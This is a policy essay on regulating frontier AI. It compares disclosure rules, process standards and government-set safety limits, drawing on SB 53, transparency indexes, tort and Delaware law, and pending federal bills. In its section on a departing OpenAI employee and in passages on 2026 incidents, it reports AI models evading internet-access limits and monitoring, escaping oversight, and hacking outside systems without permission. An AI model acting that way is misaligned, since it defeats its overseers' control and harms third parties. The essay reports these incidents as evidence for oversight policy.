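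The "trust but verify" argument starts from this ignorance. Bommasani and colleagues first set it out, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Trust but Verify* for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They describe an "evidence dilemma". If legislators prescribe safety practices now, they may entrench ones that don't work, but if they wait for better evidence, serious harm may come first. They propose that companies, which have much of the expertise, first design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and legislators use what everyone has learned to write better rules. For example, if five developers publish their methods for testing cyber risk and one method keeps finding dangers that the other four miss, a later law can require that method.

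The case for making disclosure compulsory draws on the history of the tobacco industry. Bommasani and colleagues recount how cigarette companies publicly stressed doubt about the harms of smoking while their own research confirmed them. The first American regulation, in 1966, required only a single line of warning on each packet, and much of what the companies knew came out through decades of litigation. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that policymakers need access to companies' internal risk research, and also need independent checks because a company can distort the evidence it discloses.

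SB 53 is weak on those checks. According to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also yields less evidence than earlier drafts would have. Singer and Phillips-Robins note in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025) that the final text requires companies to report fewer incidents.

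The last step, from evidence to better rules, is the least certain. Singer and Phillips-Robins describe one review that SB 53 requires, an annual state report from 2027 on whether to update the thresholds that decide which models and companies the law covers. The report does not have to cover which safety practices work. Singer, Bateman and colleagues call SB 53 a "critical first step" and say it should not be the last. But they also report that, in the year after it passed, AI models exploited previously unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. If such incidents multiply quickly, there will be less time to collect evidence before acting on it.

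### What a document can do in court

Published documents may also affect what happens after an accident. American courts often look at an industry's customs and standards to decide what counts as reasonable care, but they do not have to accept them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo that was lost.

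Kierans and colleagues apply this reasoning to voluntary AI standards. Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) suggests that developers devise a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. No law compels a company to follow this guidance, but it could still acquire some legal force. If a company has publicly acknowledged catastrophic risks, has committed itself to such standards and still has no plan, a plaintiff can present the guidance as evidence of what a reasonable developer would have done.

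They then argue that many developers already appear to be in breach of their duty of care because they seem to lack such a plan. That claim is too strong because, as they acknowledge, voluntary standards do not automatically bind a court, and because their evidence about missing plans dates from 2024. METR's later survey found conditions for halting development in eight of twelve frameworks. The finding weakens the accusation but supports the broader argument, because a plaintiff could now ask why the other four companies had no such conditions, or why one of the eight ignored its own.

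Litigation has limits that documents cannot remove. It comes after the harm, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company can pay. Plaintiffs must also show what caused the harm. Kierans and colleagues report that plaintiffs in medical cases already struggle to establish whether a doctor or an AI tool was at fault. Detailed development records would help with that. But a company that expects its statements to be used in court has a reason to promise less, which is why defenders of document rules want the law to specify what the documents must contain.

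### Why silence should give a company away

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that good companies will disclose even without a law. Economists now call this argument unravelling.

Suppose the safety work of five developers has a quality of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 respectively. Each developer knows its own quality and can prove it by publishing a report. Customers and regulators know the range but not which developer is which, so at first they treat any developer that hasn't published as average, a 3. Developers 4 and 5 are better than that, so they publish. The remaining three average 2, which gives developer 3 a reason to publish as well.

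| Round | Developers still silent | How outsiders rate a silent developer | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Nobody |

In the end only the worst developer stays silent, and its silence reveals that it is the worst. The developers need not actually go through the rounds, because each can work out the outcome in advance. This outcome also gives them a reason to improve, since developer 2 can no longer pass for a 3. Bommasani and colleagues predict a similar effect, in which disclosure combined with outside verification sets off a "race to the top".

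The argument requires that outsiders can verify what developers publish, and that they notice when a developer is silent and think worse of it. If outsiders cannot verify the reports, all five developers will claim to be a 5, and the reports will be uninformative. If they keep treating every silent developer as a 3, only 4 and 5 will publish, and 1 and 2 will have better reputations than they deserve. The burden of publishing also matters. If it is as bad for a developer as losing 1.2 points of reputation, 5 publishes, then 4, and the other three stay silent.

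### Whether AI developers fit the argument

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) is the best evidence on what AI companies choose to disclose. The researchers scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each of which measures whether a company has disclosed a particular piece of information about the resources that go into a model, the model itself, or its distribution and use. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers gathered the information for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

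The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored highest with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to earn a high one. If the unravelling argument held fully, they would have had to keep disclosing until only the worst company was withholding information.

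The trend is harder to interpret. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14 and Anthropic 5. Part of the fall reflects stricter marking. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and deliberately made several of them harder to satisfy. But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power behind its model in 2024 and withheld the figure in 2025.

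One result was that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. A good score means little if the model saw the questions during training, so a developer with no overlap should have been eager to prove it. Perhaps every developer had some overlap, or none had checked, but probably too few readers also hold this omission against a company. Some outsiders do look for omissions. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns developers' system cards into trading cards that show gaps in their reporting. Customers may matter more. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions than consumers do before they buy.

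Verification is the weaker condition. Wan and colleagues found that companies often publish safety test results but seldom publish enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives the example of a claim that training on human feedback reduced a model's toxic outputs by 80%. To check it, an outsider would need the model as it was before that training, the training settings, the reward model (a second model that scores answers during training) and the test code. Developers almost never release the reward model or the test code.

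So the unravelling argument describes AI developers poorly, at least when disclosure is voluntary. This strengthens the case for a legal duty to disclose, because the law can supply some of what is missing. When every company must report on the same topics by the same point in a release, readers can easily spot gaps, and a penalty for false statements makes it riskier for a company that is a 2 to pose as a 5. California's legislators reasoned similarly in SB 53, finding that voluntary reporting was not consistent or sufficient across developers and calling for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" (reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K*, 2026, a dataset of legal rules).

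### Specifying what a document must contain

The main objection is that a company can satisfy such a duty with a thin document. Stanford Law School points out that SB 53 neither defines an adequate risk assessment nor requires any particular test. Defenders can reply that this is a drafting fault, since a rule can specify both a document's title and its contents. Medical journals did something similar with the CONSORT guidelines, which list what a clinical trial report should include.

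McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose such a list for AI in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting results on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) that test chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. In one of their examples, OpenAI tested its o3 model on a published biology benchmark but replaced the multiple-choice format with open-ended questions. This made the test harder and more realistic, but readers can only interpret the score if they know exactly what changed.

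The standard has six groups of questions. McCaslin and colleagues think it could fairly easily be extended to cybersecurity, so the table applies it to the company whose cyber exercises are outdated.

| Group | Some of what a report must state | What this could expose in the cyber example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Which results would show or rule out a dangerous ability, with a sample task | The tasks are too easy to rule anything out |
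| Test construction and scoring | The number of tasks and the method of grading | The result rests on a handful of exercises |
| Elicitation (drawing out the model's abilities) | The exact version tested, the safeguards switched on, the techniques used | The testers gave the model no hacking tools |
| Model performance | The number of runs and the uncertainty in the results | The result comes from a single run |
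| Baseline performance | Human scores on the same test, or another point of comparison | Older models already do just as well |
| Interpretation | What would prove the conclusion wrong, how long staff had to study the results, any notable disagreements | Staff had two days, and one of them objected |

The last row comes close to a process standard, because it requires the company to document part of its reasoning. Since some test details could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave them out of the public version, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report.

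Developers don't have to use STREAM, but outsiders can already use it to assess their reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed et al., 2025) applies it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of their time, to identify where developers could improve and which items they would struggle to provide. Governments could go further. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American federal body, has released draft guidance on benchmark tests of language models, according to ExecutiveGov, and New York's new office could write a list like STREAM into its rules.

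A detailed list would make it much harder for a company to comply by producing an empty document. It would not improve the tests themselves, and McCaslin and colleagues are clear that STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. A company could meet every item by perfectly describing a poor test, though readers who know the field could then see that the test was poor. The official with ten developers to check can see for herself whether a report gives the number of runs, but she would need help from someone who has run such tests to judge whether it describes the elicitation techniques "in sufficient detail", as STREAM also requires.

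## The case for judging how decisions are reached

A company can report a test accurately and still miss a danger that the test was not designed to find. Nobody has a settled test of whether a frontier model is safe, so people who favour a process standard argue that good results are only as informative as the search for dangers behind them. Outsiders can learn from a report which dangers the staff examined, but they have to know how the staff worked to learn which ones the staff never thought of, or dropped because a launch was close.

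OpenAI met this problem in 2026 with a model trained to work on long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company kept watching the model during limited internal use and found new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. It paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of evaluations can reveal every behaviour in advance. A report on the original evaluations could have been accurate and complete but contained no sign of these failures.

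### Making companies look for trouble

Coglianese and Lazer call rules about planning "management-based regulation" and offer a theory of when a government should prefer it. Officials can prescribe a technology only if they know what works and it will work for most firms for some years. They can set a performance limit only if they can measure results. If they can do neither, they can still require firms to analyse their own hazards, because firms usually know their own operations best.

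| | Officials can measure results cheaply | Officials cannot measure results cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| Firms are alike and their technology is stable | Prescribe a technology or set a performance limit | Prescribe a technology |
| Firms differ or their technology keeps changing | Set a performance limit | Require firms to plan and manage |

Chemical safety belongs in the bottom right cell. After a 1984 accident at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people, American regulators looked for new ways to prevent such disasters. No laboratory test shows that a plant handles chemicals safely, and serious accidents are so rare that a year without one is weak evidence of safety. A 1992 federal rule therefore makes firms work out what could go wrong in each process that uses listed chemicals. They must rank the processes, partly by how many workers each could harm and whether it has caused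 incidents before, then identify safeguards and write operating procedures. The rule covers more than 25,000 sites, from drug factories to wastewater plants.

Frontier AI belongs in the same cell for slightly different reasons. Only about a dozen frontier developers have published safety frameworks, and they resemble one another more than a drug factory resembles a wastewater plant. But their technology changes quickly, so a safeguard required by law for one year's models might be useless for the next year's. Results are hard to measure because catastrophes are rare and tests miss things. The small number of developers also makes it easier to use the version of this approach in which an agency approves every firm's plan in advance. Coglianese and Lazer note that this costs too much when an agency oversees many sites, but an agency could plausibly read a dozen plans.

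Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum later applied the theory to AI in *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025). They argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed barriers, and compare management-based rules to a dog's leash, which leaves the dog room to explore but protects passers-by only if someone holds it. Their argument covers AI in general, including its many uses in other industries, so the point about variety is weaker when applied to a handful of frontier developers. The point about speed is at least as strong for them.

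The theory also explains why a company might choose not to look for danger. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a firm thinks there is a 10% chance that studying its operations will uncover a saving of $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 to the firm on average, so the firm will do it if it costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the study will uncover a problem that the regulator would make the firm spend $2 million to fix, with all the benefit going to the public. The expected value becomes:

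0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000

The firm is now better off not doing the study, even if it is free. A law that forces companies to act on what they find, without requiring them to search, can therefore lead them to search less.

California's SB 53 enforces a developer's own framework without setting a minimum standard for how thoroughly the developer must search for hazards. If the framework demands expensive safeguards once tests reveal a dangerous ability, the company has a reason to test less thoroughly. A process standard would make thorough testing a duty in itself. An inspector could ask whether the company hired people with the right training and how much effort they put into studying the hazard. Coglianese and Lazer think that firms most often have too little incentive either to search for hazards or to act on what they find, in which case the government has to enforce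 both.

They also warn that "good management" is ambiguous. The conditions that prevent officials from prescribing a technology or measuring results also make it hard for them to recognise a well-run company. A firm that does not really want to find its hazards may follow the required procedures without making a serious effort.

### What changes when people must explain themselves

A process standard assumes that people reason better if they expect to explain their reasoning. Decades of psychological experiments support this assumption only under certain conditions. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's review of the experiments, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), found that people think harder and more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they do not know. The audience should also be well informed, have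 a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reached their judgements, rather than about a particular outcome.

The timing of accountability matters because people interpret evidence as they receive it. In an experiment Tetlock published in 1983, subjects read the evidence in a murder case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Subjects who did not expect to justify their verdict, or who learned that they would have to only after reading the evidence, gave too much weight to whatever evidence came first. Those who knew beforehand did not show this bias. If the same holds for safety staff, an outside review will help most when they know about it before the first test results arrive.

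Other experiments compared people who answered for their process with people who answered for their results. In a 1992 study by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, subjects chose which of two products a company should support, learned that their choice had done badly, and then decided how to divide more money between the two. Those who expected to be judged on how they decided put less into the failing product than those who expected to be judged on the outcome. A developer that has spent a year on a model can face a similar temptation to stick with it after it does badly in a safety test. In 1996, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found that people who answered for their procedure also made better-calibrated judgements, meaning that their stated confidence more closely matched how often they were right.

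The effect has limits. Bart de Langhe and colleagues reported in 2011 that answering for process improved judgement when each clue counted separately, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on another. Some AI risks interact in this way. For example, a model's skill at hacking matters more if the model also has internet access. Accountability can also make judgement worse. In a 1989 study by Tetlock and Richard Boettger, people who had to justify their predictions were more easily swayed by irrelevant details. People also tend to shift towards their audience's view when they know it, which is a problem for safety staff who answer to an executive eager to launch.

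The result that most challenges the process case comes from *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (2017), by Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues. They randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament. Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy (outcome accountability) forecast more accurately than those held accountable for their reasoning (process accountability), and the gap grew with time. The process group was better at sharing useful knowledge with others. Combining the two produced more accurate forecasts than process accountability alone and better knowledge sharing than outcome accountability alone.

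Defenders of a process standard can reply that forecasters learn whether they were right, often within months. But a developer that releases a risky model may see nothing go wrong for years, and the first clear sign of a mistake could be a catastrophe. Rewarding good outcomes does little to improve judgement if nearly every decision, careful or careless, appears to turn out well. Where feedback is quick, as with attempts to get round a model's safeguards, the tournament's findings are a good reason to judge results too. All these experiments studied individuals with little at stake, so they are only a rough guide to how a company's committees decide when billions of dollars depend on a launch.

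### The man who oversaw the safety reports

In October 2026, David Robinson argued publicly that OpenAI, where he had worked for three and a half years, was not careful enough. He had helped draft its Preparedness Framework and had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He resigned, and *The Atlantic* published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

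Robinson wanted the debate to go beyond "specific rules or new laws" to the culture inside AI companies. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his criticism of "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. In one of his examples, OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face.

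Another failure came after OpenAI had tightened its security. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) recounts that a model in training got around the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system was supposed to shut the model down automatically, but it only alerted staff. A document stating that OpenAI monitors its models during training would still have been true. To discover the weakness beforehand, someone would have had to ask what happened after an alert and test whether the shutdown worked.

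Robinson thinks that AI companies should work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake does not lead to disaster. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling his colleagues smart and hardworking, but he said they were too busy "sprinting" from launch to launch to consider big changes, let alone make them.

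OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". He added that the company was strengthening security in its research and testing environments, working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch worrying behaviour earlier in training. There is evidence for the claim about holding models back. Constantin reports that OpenAI shelved an Astra launch that same week after the model failed the company's own safety tests. Six weeks earlier, *OpenAI needs to hit pause* (Albergotti, 2026) had described a slowdown in the company's frontier work over safety concerns.

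That slowdown came after OpenAI's models had escaped and hacked real systems, so OpenAI can cite it as proof that it stops when it needs to, and Robinson can call it another round of trial and error. The cancelled launch is better evidence for OpenAI because testing revealed the problem before the model reached the public.

OpenAI and Robinson agree that fixed tests will miss some dangers. OpenAI concludes that gradual deployment is valuable because limited use can reveal what the tests missed. Robinson fears that a failure during limited use could be too serious to learn from. The case for gradual deployment therefore depends largely on how much damage a model could do during a limited trial, and on whether the company has worked that out beforehand.

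Robinson knew how OpenAI's safety reports came about and still judged that the company fell short of the care it needed. His account is good evidence that a company can publish a long run of safety reports through a process that the person overseeing them considers inadequate. It is not enough to establish whether OpenAI is worse than its rivals or whether most of his colleagues agree with him. 凤凰网 describes online commenters who questioned his motives and wanted departing employees to disclose how much company stock they had held or sold. Others replied that being able to afford to speak out does not make someone wrong. Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said the decision to speak was his alone.

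An inspector could check some of his claims by looking for staff with a background in aviation or nuclear safety and counting the days between the last test results and each launch. "Culture" is harder to inspect, though a series of short gaps and overruled objections would be some evidence of what it is like.

Earlier accounts are consistent with this. When Jan Leike resigned in 2024 as co-leader of OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI had pledged a fifth of its computing power to that team, but Tech Brew cites a *New Yorker* report that the team received only about 1% to 2%. Outsiders could read the pledge but had to rely on insiders to find out what happened to it. People who resign are more likely than their colleagues to be unhappy with a company, so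 these accounts are a reason to investigate but cannot replace an investigation. Robinson himself concluded that stronger incentives for safety have to come from outside the company.

### How courts already judge conduct

Courts judged how people reach decisions long before AI companies existed. The duty of reasonable care in negligence law takes account of what someone knew or should have known. The American judge Learned Hand put part of the test as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

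B < P × L

Suppose that an extra month of testing would cost a developer $5 million and would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion in damage. The testing would prevent an expected loss of $10 million, twice its cost, so skipping it would be careless under the Hand formula. For AI, nobody knows the probability of harm with any confidence, but a court can still ask whether the company seriously tried to estimate it.

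The words "should have known" matter most here because they stop a company from avoiding liability by not looking for dangers. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), brought by an insulation worker made ill by asbestos, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field. They had to keep up with scientific discoveries and test their products. By that reasoning, a frontier developer would be at fault simply for failing to search for a foreseeable danger. But a negligence claim normally requires an injury, so a careless developer whose model happens to harm nobody has little to fear from one.

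Company law applies a process-based standard to boards of directors. OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware, where directors have a duty to monitor the business. Under *Caremark* (1996) and *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), directors breach this duty if they make no good-faith attempt to set up a system for reporting risks to the board, or if they have a system and consciously ignore it.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) shows how a company can have safety documents without a process for board oversight. Three people died after eating listeria-contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell. A shareholder sued the directors, who pointed out that the company was subject to food safety regulations, had safety manuals for its employees and commissioned occasional audits. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed anyway. Blue Bell made only ice cream, so food safety was too important for its directors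 to leave to others. Yet according to the complaint, the board had no committee responsible for food safety, had no regular process for discussing it and never heard about warnings that managers had received.

Delaware's duty to monitor has a clear parallel in AI, but it demands little of directors. A shareholder must show bad faith, which is much harder to prove than carelessness, and directors owe the duty to the company rather than to the public. A board that sets up a safety committee and listens to its reports will usually avoid liability, even if the committee's reasoning is poor. The duty therefore mostly tests whether a company has procedures. Negligence law comes closer to a process standard because it examines how good the care was.

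### Vagueness and hindsight

Defenders of document rules object that a duty such as reasonable care leaves companies guessing what they must do. Coglianese and Lazer write that this creates a dilemma for regulators, because inspectors may enforce a vague rule arbitrarily or let companies exploit its ambiguity, while an overly detailed rule loses the flexibility that made it attractive.

One solution is to keep the binding rule general and put the details in guidance. American food regulators publish a guide to safety plans for fish processors. Firms that follow it will probably have an acceptable plan, but they can use another method if they show scientifically that it works. Guidance for AI developers could similarly recommend that testers give a model hacking tools before concluding that it poses little cyber risk. A developer could leave the tools out but would have to defend the decision.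 However, companies and inspectors may come to treat the guidance as compulsory, which would turn the process standard back into a checklist.

Officials can also get involved earlier. Canada approves fish processors' safety plans in advance, while the United States checks them afterwards. Coglianese and Lazer think early involvement is most useful when it is hard to specify what a good plan looks like, as it is for AI. A developer that had discussed its testing plan with a regulator in advance would have less reason to complain later that nobody had told it what was expected.

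Hindsight is a more serious problem because it can distort the judgement of people who are trying to be fair. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked some subjects whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% said yes. Other subjects learned that the city had declined the precaution and that a flood had followed, and 57% of them judged the city negligent. Warning subjects about hindsight made little difference. After an AI catastrophe, jurors could easily decide that the developer should have seen it coming, even if its staff had made a sensible decision on the evidence they had.

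Reviewers can avoid hindsight bias by examining a developer's reasoning before release, when no one knows how the decision will turn out. Records made at the time also help in a later dispute, especially if they include the options that staff rejected and the objections that colleagues raised. Delaware's business judgement rule limits hindsight bias in court, because judges generally refuse to second-guess a decision that disinterested directors reached in good faith and on adequate information, even if it turned out badly.

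The same courts can fault a decision that looked successful. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), directors agreed to sell their company for well above its market price. Delaware's Supreme Court still held that they were grossly negligent, because they approved the deal at a two-hour meeting, after a short oral presentation and without studying the terms or the company's value. The judges could see that without expertise in the company's business. Deciding whether a developer chose the right tests for a new model would take much more technical knowledge, and experts might disagree about the answer.

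## The case for limits and tests set by government

Both standards leave the developer to decide how much risk is acceptable, so a developer could publish every required document, reason carefully about its evidence and still release a model that is too dangerous. Some critics therefore want the government to set that limit and someone other than the developer to test models against it. Deciding how much risk of catastrophe to accept is a choice about other people's safety, and expertise in AI gives nobody a special right to make it, even though a developer's staff may know better than anyone how likely their model is to cause a catastrophe.

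### Why companies should not set their own limit

Suppose that releasing a model would earn its developer $5 billion and bring customers another $2 billion in benefits, but carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the release leaves society $3 billion worse off on average. But if the developer is worth $500 billion, it cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $500 million and it gains $4.5 billion on average by releasing the model. Its staff could calculate and document all of this correctly and still recommend release.

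A conscientious developer might count the public's losses as its own, but it would still have rivals. Anthropic's policy, for instance, allows arguments based on the risks rivals' models already pose. Five developers could each reason soundly that one more model adds little danger, and together create a risk that none of them would have chosen.

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, examines the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The paper appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about superintelligent AI, but the views are the authors' own. It found that none of the five companies stated how much residual risk it would accept or planned to estimate the probability of disaster. NASA, by contrast, frequently publishes its estimates of the risk of catastrophic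 failure and the thresholds at which it would consider halting.

Collman and colleagues also object to how the companies treat dangers they do not understand. Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that it had overlooked no threat posing substantial risk, yet it left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not understand persuasion well enough. Collman and colleagues would accept leaving persuasion out if a supported estimate put the risk below some percentage, but not because the company lacked understanding. They expect companies to avoid such estimates, because an honest estimate of total risk could scare off investors and invite regulation.

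The newest framework Collman and colleagues reviewed dates from March 2025, and companies have since answered some of the criticism. Anthropic, for example, has promised to say whether its models' benefits justify their risks. But companies still decide what counts as justified, and publishing a number would not change that, since a company could pick a lenient one. Collman and colleagues also believe that superintelligence would most likely end in disaster, so they would probably find any limit that allowed its development too loose. Readers who think the danger is much smaller can still accept the narrower point that outsiders cannot check whether a company stayed within a limit it never stated.

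In September 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Two days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for "the government, not AI companies, to set mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards". They also asked for compulsory independent audits, more examination of models before internal or external deployment, and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

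The signatories cited that summer's incidents, in which AI models escaped human oversight, and complained that companies had not been fully open about them. They argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose. But the letter proposes no specific limit, so a lenient government standard would technically satisfy its first demand.

Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is wary of regulation but doesn't think AI companies should write their own rules. He puts a low probability on an AI catastrophe and would rather apply existing laws to particular industries, though he expects regulators to need the companies' technical advice.

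### Three federal bills

Congress now has three main proposals for federal oversight of frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ over who tests the models and whether the government sets a standard the models must meet.

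| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, as revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Reps. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Sen. Schiff | Rep. Trahan |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Condition for release | The model meets safety standards set by the government | The developer obtains approval | No binding federal safety standard |
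| Power to stop a model | The Commerce Secretary can block its release | The government can refuse approval | The government can block a dangerous model |
| Main kind of requirement | Outcome, with artifact and process duties | Depends on what approval requires | Outside checks, with an outcome limit applied case by case |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the coalition asked for. Its artifact requirements include safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Its central rule is an outcome requirement, because a developer with perfect paperwork could still lose permission to release a model that the Commerce Secretary finds unacceptably dangerous. The evaluators would test models before internal deployment too. Developers would also be liable for unintended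 actions their models take against third parties, which is another outcome rule but applies only after the harm.

The draft would also let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development, which would limit a stand-in for risk. CAISI could also require set levels of human oversight, which is closer to a process requirement. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. Before the draft appeared, Lorica doubted that anyone could enforce a pause on self-improving AI without defining the term, and asked whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count. A limit on inputs such as computing power avoids that problem, but a developer that found a more efficient training method could stay within the limit and still build a much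 more capable model.

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval, in effect a licence, before releasing an advanced model. How strict this licence is would depend on what applicants had to show. If they only had to submit a complete application, as with New York's disclosure statement, the bill would set an artifact standard that also delayed release. It would set an outcome standard if approval required evidence that the risk was below a set level.

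The FRONTIER Act does not meet the coalition's first demand because it has no binding federal safety standards. The verification organisations would have to use another measure of safety, such as the developer's own framework or their own judgement. The government's blocking power sets a limit of a kind, but developers might not learn where that limit lies until the government used that power.

To decide which companies to cover, the July version of the bill sorted larger developers into tiers by their spending on AI development over the previous three years, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). California and New York use revenue instead.

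In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed keeping advanced AI systems off the market until they met safety criteria under a testing programme run by the Department of Energy, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Under the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the programme was also meant to give Congress evidence for later rules. This partly answers people who want disclosure first and rules later, because compulsory tests can produce evidence while the approval requirement is in force.

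Without such a law, the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A written standard could therefore also protect developers, who would know in advance what would get a model blocked.

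### Anthropic's draft and the next Congress

The level of the limit matters as much as who sets it. For example, a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe within the next year might well not count as an imminent risk, however large the catastrophe.

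Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic promised to revise the draft after the criticism, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The SAFE AI Act's emergency power also depends on what Jacobs called a "serious and immediate danger", but the Act pairs it with ordinary safety standards that don't depend on such a danger.

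Those standards would come late because most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, developers would have until September 2028 to comply. The Commerce Secretary could, however, issue emergency orders almost immediately.

None of the three proposals is close to passing. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, which its sponsors released on 2 December 2026, and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a day later. Trahan published a summary of the revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the July version, has not formally joined the new one. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress convenes in January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

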